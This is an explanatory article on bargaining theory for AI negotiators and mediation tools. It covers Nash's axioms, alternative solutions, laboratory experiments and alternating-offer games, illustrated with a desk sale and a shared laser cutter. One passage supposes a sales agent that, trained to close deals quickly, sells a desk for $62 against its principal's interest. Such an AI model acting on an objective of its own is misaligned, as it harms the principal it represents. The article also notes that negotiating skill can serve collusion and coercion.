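# Bargaining theory for AI negotiators and mediation tools

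## What is a bargaining problem, and what roles can AI systems play in one?

Bargaining theory is the branch of economics and game theory that studies how parties who would all gain from an agreement settle on one, and why they sometimes fail to. Much of it builds on *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), a short article in which the mathematician John Nash described two people who "have the opportunity to collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way". They can disagree because more than one agreement would help them both. Nash's examples were a single seller facing a single buyer, trade between two states, and an employer negotiating with a labour union. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) adds treaties that prevent wars and settlements that spare two litigants the cost of a trial.

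### A desk for sale

Suppose a seller will take no less than $60 for a desk, and a buyer will pay no more than $100. These limits are the parties' *reservation values*, the worst terms each would accept. They usually depend on what each party could do instead. For example, a dealer may have offered the seller $60, and the buyer may know of an equally good desk for $100. Negotiators call a party's best fallback its "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", or BATNA.

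Any price between $60 and $100 leaves both the seller and the buyer better off than no sale. At $80, the seller gets $20 more than their minimum and the buyer pays $20 less than their maximum. At $65, the seller gains $5 and the buyer gains $35. At any price *p*, the gains are *p* − 60 and 100 − *p*, so they always add up to $40. This $40 is the *surplus*, the total the parties gain from an agreement compared with disagreement, and the price determines only how they divide it.

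A *bargaining problem* consists of a *disagreement point* and a *feasible set*. The disagreement point is the payoffs the parties receive if they reach no agreement, which is (0, 0) when payoffs are measured as gains over no sale. The feasible set is all the combinations of payoffs that some agreement would give them. For the desk, it is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (40, 0) and (0, 40). Every certain sale lies on the sloping edge, and points inside the triangle represent agreements that waste part of the possible gain. For example, if the parties agree to toss a coin and trade at $80 only if it lands heads, each gains $10 on average, whereas a certain sale at $80 would give each $20.

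An agreement is *Pareto efficient* when no other agreement would make one party better off without making another worse off. The coin toss is not Pareto efficient, but every certain sale within the range is, including a sale at $99 that leaves the buyer with a gain of one dollar. Efficiency therefore rules out wasteful agreements but does not determine the price.

The parties can reach, on average, any point on the straight line between two agreements by tossing a (possibly weighted) coin to choose between them. This let Nash assume that the feasible set has no dents or gaps, even when the item at stake cannot be divided. He noted that a fair bargain might sometimes be to let chance decide who gains.

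Nash also assumed that both people are highly rational, have equal bargaining skill, and fully know each other's tastes. The last assumption is strong because real buyers and sellers hide their limits.

### What a utility number measures

The payoffs so far have been in dollars, but the theory generally uses *utilities*, numbers that represent one person's preferences, including preferences about risk. Nash took the method for assigning these numbers from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. It involves asking a person to choose between guaranteed outcomes and gambles.

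If the desk buyer's utility is set at 1 for a gain of $40 and 0 for no sale, and the buyer thinks a certain gain of $15 is exactly as good as an even chance of $40 or nothing, then $15 has utility 0.5. This is higher than the 0.375 it would have if utility were proportional to money, because the buyer dislikes risk. Nash listed the assumptions that make such a scale possible. Roughly, the person can rank any two prospects, the rankings never form a cycle, any prospect ranked between two others is as good as some gamble between those two, and swapping equally good prospects inside a gamble makes no difference to the person. The utility of a gamble is then the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

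The zero and the unit of this utility scale are arbitrary. If *u* represents someone's preferences, so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit can both measure the same temperature. Nash set each person's zero at the outcome without cooperation, but the unit is still arbitrary. So if two people each gain "20 units of utility", that is no reason to think they benefit equally.

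Whether utility can be compared between people is an old dispute. Narens and Luce (1983) report that many economic theorists have thought it impossible, usually on grounds like those of the nineteenth-century economist W. S. Jevons, who saw no means of comparing the amount of feeling in one mind with that in another. In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, Shapley (1967) argued that a theory of bargaining needs more than a ranking of outcomes, because haggling tests how badly each side wants things and so makes differences in utility comparable between the bargainers. He did not build on such comparisons, though, and treated comparison as a "nonbasic, derivative concept" (*Utility comparison and the theory of games*, 2009 reprint). The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Jevons was speaking of feelings, while Shapley's comparisons come out of the bargaining and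 don't require anyone to know what another person feels.

The problem is usually minor in small commercial deals. Nash observed that money can stand in for utility when each extra dollar matters about as much as the last over the range at stake. That is plausible for a $40 difference in the price of a desk, but much less so for the sale of a family's only house.

### Adding a delivery date

Suppose the limits of $60 and $100 assume delivery in four weeks, when the seller's van will be on the buyer's street anyway. The buyer would pay $30 more to have the desk this week, but that would take a special trip costing the seller $10. Delivery in two weeks would be worth an extra $15 to the buyer and would cost the seller $5.

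| Delivery | Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | $80 | $20 | $20 | $40 |
| Two weeks | $90 | $25 | $25 | $50 |
| This week | $100 | $30 | $30 | $60 |
| This week | $75 | $5 | $55 | $60 |

The seller agrees to deliver sooner, since the date matters less to the seller than to the buyer, and the buyer agrees to pay more. Both do better with delivery this week at any price between $90 and $110 than with a four-week wait at $80. The $80 bargain was efficient when price was the only issue, but it isn't now that the date is negotiable too. Meeting in the middle on the date leaves $10 of possible gains unclaimed, a common problem when parties compromise on each issue separately.

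*Distributive bargaining* is bargaining over a fixed surplus, where one party's extra dollar comes from the other. *Integrative bargaining* covers several issues that the parties value differently, so trading concessions enlarges the surplus. Most real negotiations contain both. Choosing the best delivery date raises the surplus from $40 to $60, but the parties must still negotiate a price to divide it. The last row of the table is fully efficient, yet the seller prefers the original deal.

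Money makes these trades easy, but people can also make them without it. Nash worked through a barter between two people, Bill and Jack, who own nine small goods between them. The table lists each good's utility to each person.

| Good | Owner | Utility to Bill | Utility to Jack | Jack's utility ÷ Bill's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 | 1 |
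| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

Under Nash's rule for choosing an agreement, Bill gives Jack the book, whip, ball and bat and receives the pen, toy and knife. Bill gives up goods worth 8 to him and gets goods worth 20, a gain of 12. Jack gives up goods worth 4 to him and gets goods worth 9, a gain of 5.

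The ball goes to Jack, although it is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack. Those two numbers can't be compared because the columns use different units. What matters is how the goods compare with one another, which the last column shows. Jack gets everything from the ball upwards, and Bill gets everything from the knife downwards. Multiplying all of Jack's utilities by ten would not change the order of the goods.

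To find such trades, the parties have to learn each other's priorities, which creates a conflict between integrative and distributive bargaining. A buyer who admits that fast delivery is worth $30 shows the seller where the larger surplus lies, but the seller can then use that information to charge $29 for the faster van.

### Three questions

Bargaining theorists study which agreement would be fair, which agreement self-interested parties will reach, and which rules make agreement likely. People often conflate these questions. Nash, for example, described his solution both as what each person should expect to get and as a "fair bargain".

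A theory of fair agreement takes the form of a *bargaining solution*, a rule that selects one agreement for every bargaining problem. For the desk, $80 looks like the obvious choice, but less so if the buyer is poor or if the parties have to divide something other than money. In those cases, rival solutions select different agreements.

Predicting what self-interested parties will do is a separate task, because the outcome may depend on who makes the offers, who can more easily wait and how good each side's fallback is. For example, if the dealer raises the standing offer to $90, the seller's reservation value rises with it. The surplus shrinks to $10, and the seller will no longer accept the $80 price that seemed fair, even though the desk and the buyer haven't changed.

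The remaining question, for whoever sets up the negotiation, is which *mechanism* to use. A mechanism is a fixed procedure that turns the parties' messages into an outcome. For example, each party writes down a price in secret, and they trade halfway between the two if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. The designer wants to avoid *bargaining failure*, which means ending in disagreement or damaging conflict when some agreement would have been better for everyone. The secret-price procedure can fail this way. If the seller writes $90 and the buyer writes $70, each hoping for a better price, they lose a sale that both wanted.

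### Four places for an AI system

An AI system could take part in the sale of the desk as an adviser, a delegate, a mediator or a party in its own right.

An adviser helps one side prepare. It might suggest that the buyer open at $65, but the buyer decides whether to make that offer. Software for this purpose is much older than today's language models. *A mobile negotiation agent embedded hybrid online purchasing system* describes "negotiation support systems" that build reservation values, target outcomes and fallback options into quantitative models.

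A *delegate* is an agent authorised to make and accept offers for its *principal* (the person, firm or state it represents), so a human no longer checks each offer. If the buyer meant "$100 including delivery" and the software interpreted this as "$100 plus delivery", the buyer may discover the mistake only after the deal is done. Computer scientists call the study of how to design such agents automated negotiation. *Introduction to Automated Negotiation* (de Jonge, 2025) teaches students to write negotiating programs and test them in simulation, with chapters on modelling the opponent and judging how well a program negotiates.

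Unlike a delegate, a *mediator* works for both sides. It helps the parties agree but, unlike an arbitrator, cannot bind either of them to terms. It may hear things that neither party would tell the other, such as their reservation values, so each has to trust it with information that the other could exploit.

An AI system with its own objectives takes the place of the buyer or the seller. The feasible set then includes its payoffs, and any agreement must give it at least what it could get by walking away.

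In practice, the distinction between a delegate and a party can be unclear. Suppose a firm trains a sales agent to close as many deals as possible, and the agent sells the desk for $62 within a minute. Nobody meant to give the agent its own objectives, but the seller was in effect bargaining alongside another party with an interest in closing quickly.

### Cooperative AI

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) set out a research programme for the field that covers all four roles. It defines *cooperative AI* as AI research aimed at helping individuals, whether humans or machines, find ways to improve their joint welfare. This includes work on AI agents that cooperate well, tools such as translation that help people cooperate, and better institutions for whole populations.

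Dafoe and colleagues base their case partly on what the field had neglected. Its successes at chess, Go and two-player poker came in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. They sorted papers by keyword and counted citations, a method they call a rough proxy. Of the citations that machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers gave to multi-agent work, around 10 to 15% went to work on games of pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers and 4% for other multi-agent research. Whatever the exact figures, a program that has played only such games has never been in a situation where both players would prefer an agreement to a fight.

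Bargaining is what Dafoe and colleagues call a mixed-motive situation, in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The buyer and seller of the desk both want a sale, but the buyer wants a low price and the seller wants a high one. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish cooperation in such situations from *alignment*, which means making an AI system want what its principal intends. They call alignment a "vertical" problem, between a human and a machine that should serve that human, and cooperation a "horizontal" one, between principals whose interests all count. A sales agent that sells too cheaply has a vertical fault. Two perfectly loyal agents can still fail horizontally if each holds out for a better price for its principal until the sale collapses.

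Under the programme, cooperation requires four things: understanding of other agents, communication, commitment and institutions. Understanding and communication address information problems, such as when the seller overestimates what the buyer can pay. A *commitment* is a binding restriction that a party places on its own later choices. Without one, a sale can fail because the buyer will not pay before delivery and the seller will not deliver before payment. Dafoe and colleagues cite prominent scholarship that says rational parties fail to cooperate only because of information or commitment problems, although some writers add a third cause, stakes that the parties cannot divide. Negotiation platforms count as institutions because they set the rules under which others bargain.

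The same paper also describes the harm that cooperative skill can do. "Surplus" and "Pareto efficient" cover only the parties to the negotiation. Two furniture shops that agree never to sell a desk below $95 have solved their own bargaining problem at their customers' expense. Skills that help a negotiator find a deal also help with coercion. A seller who knows the buyer's limit can propose a price that both will accept, but can also insist on $99.

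Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless hypothesize that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to make people better off overall. They argue that cooperative skill directly benefits those who cooperate, while gains in coercive skill on both sides largely cancel out, as when two chess players both take lessons. They acknowledge that this cancelling works best where coercion only transfers wealth and destroys nothing. The hypothesis also requires the gains to be widely shared, which would not be the case if only the seller could afford an expert AI negotiator.

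## Which division of the gains should the parties agree on?

When the desk's delivery date is fixed, all the main theories of fair division allow a price of $80, because the buyer and seller are in symmetric positions. The theories lead to different divisions once those positions are no longer symmetric.

Suppose Ana and Ben each run a small workshop and can jointly rent a laser cutter for 100 hours a month. Neither can afford it alone, so both gain nothing if they fail to agree, and the disagreement point is (0, 0). An hour is worth 1 unit of utility to Ana and half a unit to Ben, and Ben has only enough work for 80 hours. If *u*_A and *u*_B are their utilities, the possible deals are those with *u*_A + 2*u*_B ≤ 100 and *u*_B ≤ 40, where neither utility is negative. As in Nash's barter example, Ana's units of utility cannot be compared with Ben's.

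### Nash's axioms

Instead of arguing for a particular division, Nash listed properties that a reasonable rule should have and proved that only one rule has them all. Bargaining theorists call such properties *axioms*, and they now usually count four in his theory:

- Efficiency: the rule never selects a deal when another deal would make both parties better off.
- Symmetry: if the feasible set looks the same from both sides, both parties get the same utility. Nash took this to express equal bargaining skill.
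- Scale invariance: changing the zero or the unit of one person's utility scale does not change the deal. Nash did not number this among his assumptions, but he relied on it by treating the choice of scale as arbitrary.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the rule selects a deal from a large set, and some of the other deals then become unavailable, it still selects that deal.

The rule that satisfies all four selects the deal with the largest product of gains, (*u*_A − *d*_A)(*u*_B − *d*_B), where *d*_A and *d*_B are the parties' payoffs if they don't agree. If Ana and Ben use all the hours, *u*_A = 100 − 2*u*_B, and the product is (100 − 2*u*_B)*u*_B. Its maximum is 1,250, when *u*_B = 25 and *u*_A = 50. The *Nash solution* is therefore (50, 25), or 50 hours each.

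Only multiplying the gains satisfies the axioms. Suppose we measure Ana's utility in units of 50 and Ben's in units of 25, so that the deal (50, 25) becomes (1, 1). By scale invariance, this cannot change who gets which hours. If *x* and *y* are the rescaled utilities, the limit on hours becomes *x* + *y* ≤ 2 and Ben's limit becomes *y* ≤ 1.6. Without Ben's limit, the feasible set would be a symmetric triangle, and (1, 1) would be the only deal that is both efficient and symmetric, so the rule would select it. Restoring Ben's limit removes some deals but not (1, 1), so by independence of irrelevant alternatives the rule must still select (1, 1), which is (50, 25) in the original units.

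The same steps work for any convex feasible set (one without dents). Rescaling each party's gains puts the deal with the largest product of gains at (1, 1). No available deal can have *x* + *y* greater than 2. If one did, the parties could toss a weighted coin that gave them that deal with a small probability and (1, 1) otherwise, and the product of their average gains would exceed 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a symmetric set whose edge is the line *x* + *y* = 2, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

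Nash's result depends heavily on independence of irrelevant alternatives, the most disputed of the four axioms. Nash defended it by arguing that if two rational people would settle on a certain deal with every option open, they should be willing to agree in advance to give up some of the other options.

### Options that nobody chooses

Under Nash's rule, Ben gets 50 hours with or without his 80-hour limit. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different set of four axioms, which also single out one rule. The survey *Axiomatic theory of bargaining with a fixed number of agents* (2010) describes their rule and the egalitarian one as a very serious challenge to the central place Nash's rule had held until the mid-1970s.

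The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* gives both parties the same fraction of their maximum gain and makes that fraction as large as possible. Each party's maximum is the most it could get without leaving the other worse off than under disagreement, which is 100 for Ana and 40 for Ben. The largest common fraction is five ninths, so the deal is about (55.6, 22.2), or 55.6 hours for Ana and 44.4 for Ben. If Ben had enough work to fill all 100 hours, his maximum would rise to 50, the common fraction would fall to a half, and the deal would move to (50, 25).

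Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule keeps efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance but replaces independence of irrelevant alternatives with *monotonicity*. Suppose Ana's best possible result stays the same, and for each utility she might get, the most Ben could get rises or stays the same. Monotonicity requires that Ben get no less than before.

Nash's rule can violate this. Suppose the rental firm adds a second work table, so Ben can run some of his jobs beside Ana's. The possible deals now satisfy *u*_A + 4*u*_B ≤ 180, where Ana can still get at most 100 and Ben at most 40. If Ana gets 50, for example, Ben can now get 32.5 instead of 25. But Nash's rule selects (90, 22.5), so Ben ends up worse off even though the second table only widened his options. This happens because Ana now gains four units of utility, instead of two, for each unit Ben gives up, so the product rises when he gives up a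 little. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects about (69.2, 27.7), which is better for both of them than their old deal under that rule.

However, the Kalai–Smorodinsky deal depends on options that nobody will choose. Ben's share rises from 44.4 to 50 hours if he can show that he has work for the last 20 hours of the month, even though he will never get those hours, so he has a reason to invent the work. If software lists the possible deals, adding or omitting an extreme option can change the result in the same way.

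### Equal gains or the largest total

Ehud Kalai's *egalitarian solution* of 1977 gives both parties the same gain over disagreement and makes that gain as large as possible. Ana and Ben each gain about 33.3, so Ana gets 33.3 hours and Ben gets 66.7, because he needs two hours to gain what she gains in one. The solution satisfies monotonicity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, but not scale invariance.

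Requiring equal gains can also waste part of the surplus. If Ben had work for only 40 hours, his utility could not exceed 20, and exactly equal gains would mean (20, 20). The machine would stand idle for 40 hours that Ana could use. The (20, 20) deal satisfies Nash's form of efficiency, since no other deal would make both better off, but it is not Pareto efficient. A variant gives Ana the idle hours, for a deal of (60, 20).

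The *utilitarian rule* maximises the sum of the utilities. Ana gets all 100 hours, because each hour adds twice as much to the sum if it goes to her rather than to Ben, and the deal is (100, 0). Ben is no worse off than under disagreement, but he has no reason to sign.

Equality can also mean equal sacrifice. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) describes an *equal-loss* rule, under which both parties fall short of their best possible result by the same amount. Ana would get about 73.3 and Ben about 13.3, each about 26.7 short of their maximum. So two people who accept equality as the goal and agree on how to measure utility can still disagree about what to equalise.

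Suppose someone now records Ben's utility in units half the size, which doubles all his numbers without changing his work or preferences. An hour then counts as 1 unit for either of them, and the egalitarian rule gives them 50 hours each, which is almost 17 fewer for Ben than before. The utilitarian total is the same however they divide the hours, as long as Ben gets no more than he can use. If his numbers had tripled instead, the utilitarian rule would have given him 80 hours. Nash's rule gives them 50 hours each whichever units Ben uses.

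| Rule | Hours (Ana, Ben) | Without Ben's limit | With Ben's utilities doubled | Axioms it drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | Monotonicity |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 55.6, 44.4 | 50, 50 | 55.6, 44.4 | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
| Egalitarian | 33.3, 66.7 | 33.3, 66.7 | 50, 50 | Scale invariance |
| Utilitarian | 100, 0 | 100, 0 | Any split of all the hours that Ben can use | Scale invariance, monotonicity |

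With Ben's numbers doubled, 50 hours each gives equal gains, and no other split gives a larger total or product. Rachmilevitch credits the economist John Harsanyi with proving in 1959 that a two-person problem can be rescaled in this way, so that the egalitarian, utilitarian and Nash deals coincide. Nash's rule therefore does apply an exchange rate between Ana's utility and Ben's, but it derives the rate from the shape of the feasible set, without using information about how much either of them benefits. Shapley had this kind of derived comparison in mind.

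Rachmilevitch also reports that Nash's rule is the only two-party rule that is scale invariant, does not jump when the feasible set changes slightly, and gives each party at least the smaller of its egalitarian and utilitarian payoffs. This makes Nash's rule look like a compromise between the egalitarian and utilitarian rules.

### Ratings from real people

To apply the egalitarian or the utilitarian rule, a mediation tool has to compare Ana's gains with Ben's. Asking them to rate each schedule from 0 to 10 doesn't provide a common unit, because Ana may rate strictly and Ben generously. An egalitarian rule would then give Ben fewer hours, because his generous ratings make him look better off than he is.

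The two rules also reward opposite kinds of misreporting. Ben can get 80 hours from the egalitarian rule by halving all his ratings, which makes him look hard to please, or from the utilitarian rule by tripling them. Neither change affects the result under Nash's rule or Kalai and Smorodinsky's, although Ben could still lie about which schedules he prefers or what he would do without a deal.

An obvious repair is to rescale each person's ratings so that disagreement counts as 0 and their best deal as 1, then choose the deal with the highest total. This is the *relative utilitarian* rule. Peitler, an economist at the University of Vienna, defends it on the ground that randomising over different actions should make parties neither strictly better off nor strictly worse off, a requirement that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions do not meet. The rule is scale invariant, but it is very sensitive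 to each party's best option. For Ana and Ben it selects (20, 40), which gives Ben all 80 hours he can use, because each hour moves him further towards his low maximum than it moves Ana towards her high one. Without his limit, every way of dividing all the hours would tie. A tool that rescales ratings in this way treats everyone's best option as equally good for them, without measuring how much anyone benefits.

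When the parties can pay each other, money gives them a common unit for comparing gains. Rachmilevitch notes that comparing utilities is most natural when they stand for willingness to pay for shares of a resource. But people with little money are usually willing to pay less, so choosing the division with the largest total in dollars tends to favour the rich. He reads scale invariance as a principle of justice that counters this, under which a person's share should not depend on how intensely the other party is willing to pay.

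Nash's rule avoids the comparison but still needs careful measurement. A rating of 0 must stand for disagreement, but a user may well take it to mean the worst schedule on the list. The ratings must also reflect how the user would choose among gambles, which satisfaction scores may not do. As a result, disliking risk can reduce a person's share even when the deal involves no gamble. Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing $100. Ana's utility is proportional to the amount she gets, and Ben's is the square root of the amount he gets, so he dislikes risk. Nash's rule gives Ana about $67 and Ben about $33.

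### The party with the better fallback

Nash's product multiplies the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal, so a better fallback raises a party's share. If Ana could get 20 units of utility from another machine on her own, the product becomes (*u*_A − 20)*u*_B, and the deal moves from (50, 25) to (60, 20). Ben loses 5 units even though his own position and the laser cutter are unchanged.

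The other rules that measure gains also respond to Ana's new fallback. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects (60, 20) too, and the egalitarian rule moves to about (46.7, 26.7). Only the utilitarian rule treats the fallback as nothing more than a minimum. No rule can ignore fallbacks completely, because Ana will reject any deal that gives her less than 20. Whether she should get more than that because she could manage without Ben is a moral question. One could argue that she brings more to the partnership. But if she has the other machine only because she inherited money, a rule that gives her more for her fallback carries that advantage into the new deal.

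A party can also gain by making the other side's fallback worse. Nash's 1950 article excludes this by assuming that neither person can affect the other without consent. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to include threats. If Ana could credibly threaten to make Ben lose 20 units if they failed to agree, the disagreement point would be (0, −20), and maximising the product would give (70, 15). Ana would gain 20 units without carrying out the threat. Nash's solution can still be a good forecast in such cases, and models in which parties alternate offers give one reason to expect it, but few people would call (70, 15) a fair way to share the machine.

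### More than two parties

Nash's rule extends directly to any number of parties who must all consent. It selects the deal with the largest product of everyone's gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule extends less well. *An impossibility result concerning n-person bargaining games* shows that with more than two parties the rule is not always Pareto efficient, and that no rule that is always efficient can keep the other properties that characterise the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule for two parties.

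For example, suppose that Ana and Ben must divide a single day on the machine, and Cal sells the material to whoever uses it. Ana gains *a*, her share of the day, Ben gains *b*, his share, and Cal gains *a* + *b*. Each of the three could get at most 1. If all three must get the same fraction of their maximum, each gets a half, since Ana and Ben cannot both get more. But when Ana and Ben each use half the day, Cal could have a full 1 without reducing Ana's or Ben's gain. Nash's rule gives him the full 1, and so does a *lexicographic* version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which keeps raising the gains of those who can still gain after the others have reached their limit. *Bargaining, Conditional Consistency, and Weighted Lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions* (Driesen, 2015) studies this version for many parties.

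Some arguments for Nash's rule also hold only for two parties. Rachmilevitch shows that with three or more, no scale-invariant rule can always give everyone at least the smaller of their egalitarian and utilitarian payoffs. All these rules assume that a deal needs everyone's consent. If Ana and Ben could rent the machine without Cal, their private deal would matter too, and a single disagreement point would not describe it.

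### Do people follow the axioms?

Experiments can test whether people's bargains satisfy the axioms. Nydegger and Owen (1974), in *Two-person bargaining*, had 30 pairs of undergraduates bargain face to face. Ten pairs divided a dollar, and all of them split it evenly. Another ten divided a dollar under a rule that one player could receive at most 60 cents, and all of them still split it evenly, as independence of irrelevant alternatives requires. The last ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, worth 1 cent each to one player and 2 cents each to the other. By scale invariance and symmetry, each player should get 30 chips. All ten pairs instead gave 40 chips to the player with the 1-cent chips and 20 to the other, so that both earned 40 cents.

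Nydegger and Owen treated money as utility, and a defender of Nash could object that people value money differently. Roth and Malouf (1979), in *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*, designed an experiment to meet this objection, in which players bargained over 100 lottery tickets. A player who got 40% of the tickets had a 40% chance of winning a personal cash prize and otherwise won nothing. If winning the prize has utility 1 and winning nothing has utility 0, a 40% chance of the prize has utility 0.4, however the player feels about risk or money. So if players cared only about their own winnings, the experimenters knew the feasible set of utilities without measuring anyone's tastes.

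Players exchanged messages and proposals anonymously through separate computer terminals. Each played four games in random order against different opponents. In 11 pairs, both players knew both prizes, and in 8 pairs, each player knew only their own. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) reviews the results. The table shows player 1's average lead over player 2 in percentage points of the tickets.

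| Prizes (player 1, player 2) | Most tickets player 2 may get | Lead when both prizes are known | Lead when each knows only their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, $1 | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $1, $1 | 60% | 1.9 | −1.3 |
| $1.25, $3.75 | 100% | 34.6 | −2.5 |
| $1.25, $3.75 | 60% | 21.6 | 2.5 |

Nash's solution predicts an even split of the tickets, a lead of 0, in every game. Players who did not know each other's prizes came very close to that. When both knew that player 2's prize was three times as large, player 1 got many more tickets, though on average fewer than the 75% that would have equalised expected winnings. A theory that uses only the feasible set and the disagreement point cannot explain this effect, because knowing the prizes changes neither.

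A 1982 experiment by Roth and Malouf contradicts scale invariance even when information is private. The earlier even splits among players who knew only their own prizes were consistent with scale invariance, but Roth and Malouf noticed that the players might instead have been dividing equally whatever they could both see. To test this, they had players divide chips. In some games, each chip for player 2 used up two of the 150 available, so player 1 could get at most 150 chips and player 2 at most 75. Scale invariance predicts that player 1 will get 37.5 more chips than player 2 in these games. When players knew only the value of their own chips, the average difference was between 2.0 and 7.3 chips in the four relevant sets of games, because players mostly chose equal numbers of chips.

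But players did not always insist on equality. In another game that Roth and Malouf report, one deal gave player 1 a 60% chance of the large prize and player 2 a 30% chance. An equal deal would have given both players 30%, halving player 1's chance without helping player 2. Players chose the unequal deal in 17 of 19 trials.

A defender of Nash can reply that people who care about fairness have utilities that also depend on the other person's winnings, so the lottery tickets did not determine the utilities. That would save the axiom but make Nash's solution much harder to use, since a designer would first have to measure how much each party minds inequality. The outcome also depends on what the bargainers know. Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, varied which bargainer knew both prizes, which were $20 and $5. According to the lecture slides *Nash Bargaining*,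 agreements depended mainly on whether the player with the $5 prize knew both. When only that player knew, and the players had not been told who knew what, 33% of the games ended in disagreement, compared with 8% when neither knew the other's prize.

A larger modern test, *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2020), gave much the same results on the axioms. Its participants, 102 people in Paris and 108 in Tokyo, nearly all students, played the owners of virtual chicken farms. Pairs had five minutes to divide 150 hens by chat and numerical proposals. They did this in up to 12 situations, which varied how many eggs each farm's hens laid, how the eggs were taxed and how many hens each farm got without a deal. The agreements supported efficiency, symmetry, independence of irrelevant alternatives and monotonicity, but not scale invariance. Both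 the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions predicted the agreements poorly.

The most common agreement was an equal division of earnings. Some pairs chose it even when one player would have earned more by refusing to deal, but they rarely did so when that player would have received at least 62% less than their fallback. On average, the agreements were closest to a solution called *deal-me-out*, which selects the deal nearest to equal payoffs among those that leave nobody below their fallback. If Ana had a fallback of 40, deal-me-out would select (40, 30), while Nash's rule would select (70, 15). So people gave a good fallback much less weight than Nash's rule does.

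In a later experiment, *On scale invariance*, Navarro and Veszteg found that the axiom held when the relevant information was private and the rescaling affected only the ends of the utility scale, but failed when the rescaling changed the units. Together with Roth and Malouf's results, this suggests that what a mediation tool displays can change the deal. If Ana and Ben see only the hours, they will probably settle near 50 each, but seeing what each earns from the machine would probably move them towards equal earnings. These experiments mostly involved students dividing one simple resource for small sums, so the tendency towards equality may be weaker in a dispute over several issues, where the parties may not agree on what an equal division would be.

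## What division follows when each side pursues its own interest?

Nash's axioms don't cover how the parties negotiate, including who speaks first, how long the talks may last and what each side can threaten. To predict what self-interested parties will do, game theorists write these rules down as a game and look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of plans where neither party could do better by changing only its own. Nash saw this as a second way to derive his solution.

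### Naming a share

In the *Nash demand game*, both parties simultaneously state how much of the surplus they want. If the demands fit within the surplus, each party gets what it asked for. Otherwise there is no deal.

Suppose the desk's seller demands $30 of the $40 surplus and the buyer demands $10. This is a Nash equilibrium because if either asks for more, the sale fails, and if either asks for less, they get less money. Every other split of the full $40 is also an equilibrium, including $39 and $1. Gerding, van Bragt and La Poutré (2000), in *Scientific Approaches and Techniques for Negotiation*, point out that some equilibria involve no deal. If both parties demand more than the whole surplus, neither can make the sale possible by changing only their own demand.

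Self-interest therefore doesn't determine the price in this game, but a convention could. If everyone in town splits the difference, demanding $20 is the best reply to what the other party will probably demand.

*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) sets out Nash's own answer, which was to add a little doubt about the size of the surplus. A higher total demand then makes failure slightly more likely. An extra dollar adds the same risk whoever demands it, but it raises a $10 demand by 10% and a $30 demand by only 3.3%. At $30 and $10, at least one party would therefore want to change its demand. The parties' incentives balance only when their demands are equal, and both demands approach $20 as the doubt shrinks.

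Ana and Ben are dividing 100 hours on a laser cutter. An extra unit of utility for Ben uses two hours, so it adds twice as much risk as an extra unit for Ana. Their demands balance when Ana's is twice Ben's, which gives Nash's solution of (50, 25). However, this requires both parties to have the same doubts, and there are still equilibria in which they never agree.

### Taking turns

The simplest procedure with turns is the *ultimatum game*, in which the seller names a price and the buyer can only accept or refuse. The buyer might threaten to refuse any price above $80. But if the seller names $99 anyway, a buyer who cares only about money will accept, because a gain of $1 is better than nothing.

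Game theorists exclude such empty threats by looking for a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, in which each party's plan remains in its interest at every point the game could reach. If the price can be any amount, including fractions of a cent, the ultimatum game has only one such equilibrium, in which the seller demands the whole $40 and the buyer accepts.

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein solved a game in which the parties alternate offers with no limit on the number of turns. Impatience, measured by a *discount factor*, pushes them to agree. A party with a discount factor of 0.95 values a share agreed one turn later at 95% of the same share agreed now.

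Let the surplus be 1, and let the seller propose first. The seller's discount factor is δ₁ and the buyer's is δ₂. The seller's share is *x* when the seller proposes, and the buyer's share is *y* when the buyer proposes.

1. A buyer who refuses gets *y* one turn later, which is worth δ₂*y* now. The seller has no reason to offer more than that, and the buyer would refuse less, so 1 − *x* = δ₂*y*.
2. The same reasoning applies when the buyer proposes, so 1 − *y* = δ₁*x*.
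3. Substituting the second equation into the first gives *x* = 1 − δ₂(1 − δ₁*x*), and therefore *x* = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

With discount factors of 0.95 for the seller and 0.90 for the buyer, the seller gets 0.10/0.145, or about 0.69, of the surplus, and the desk sells for about $87.59. If both had a discount factor of 0.95, the seller would get about 0.51, a small lead that comes only from proposing first. Patience matters much more than proposing first in this example, since the price would fall only to $86.21 if the less patient buyer made the first proposal.

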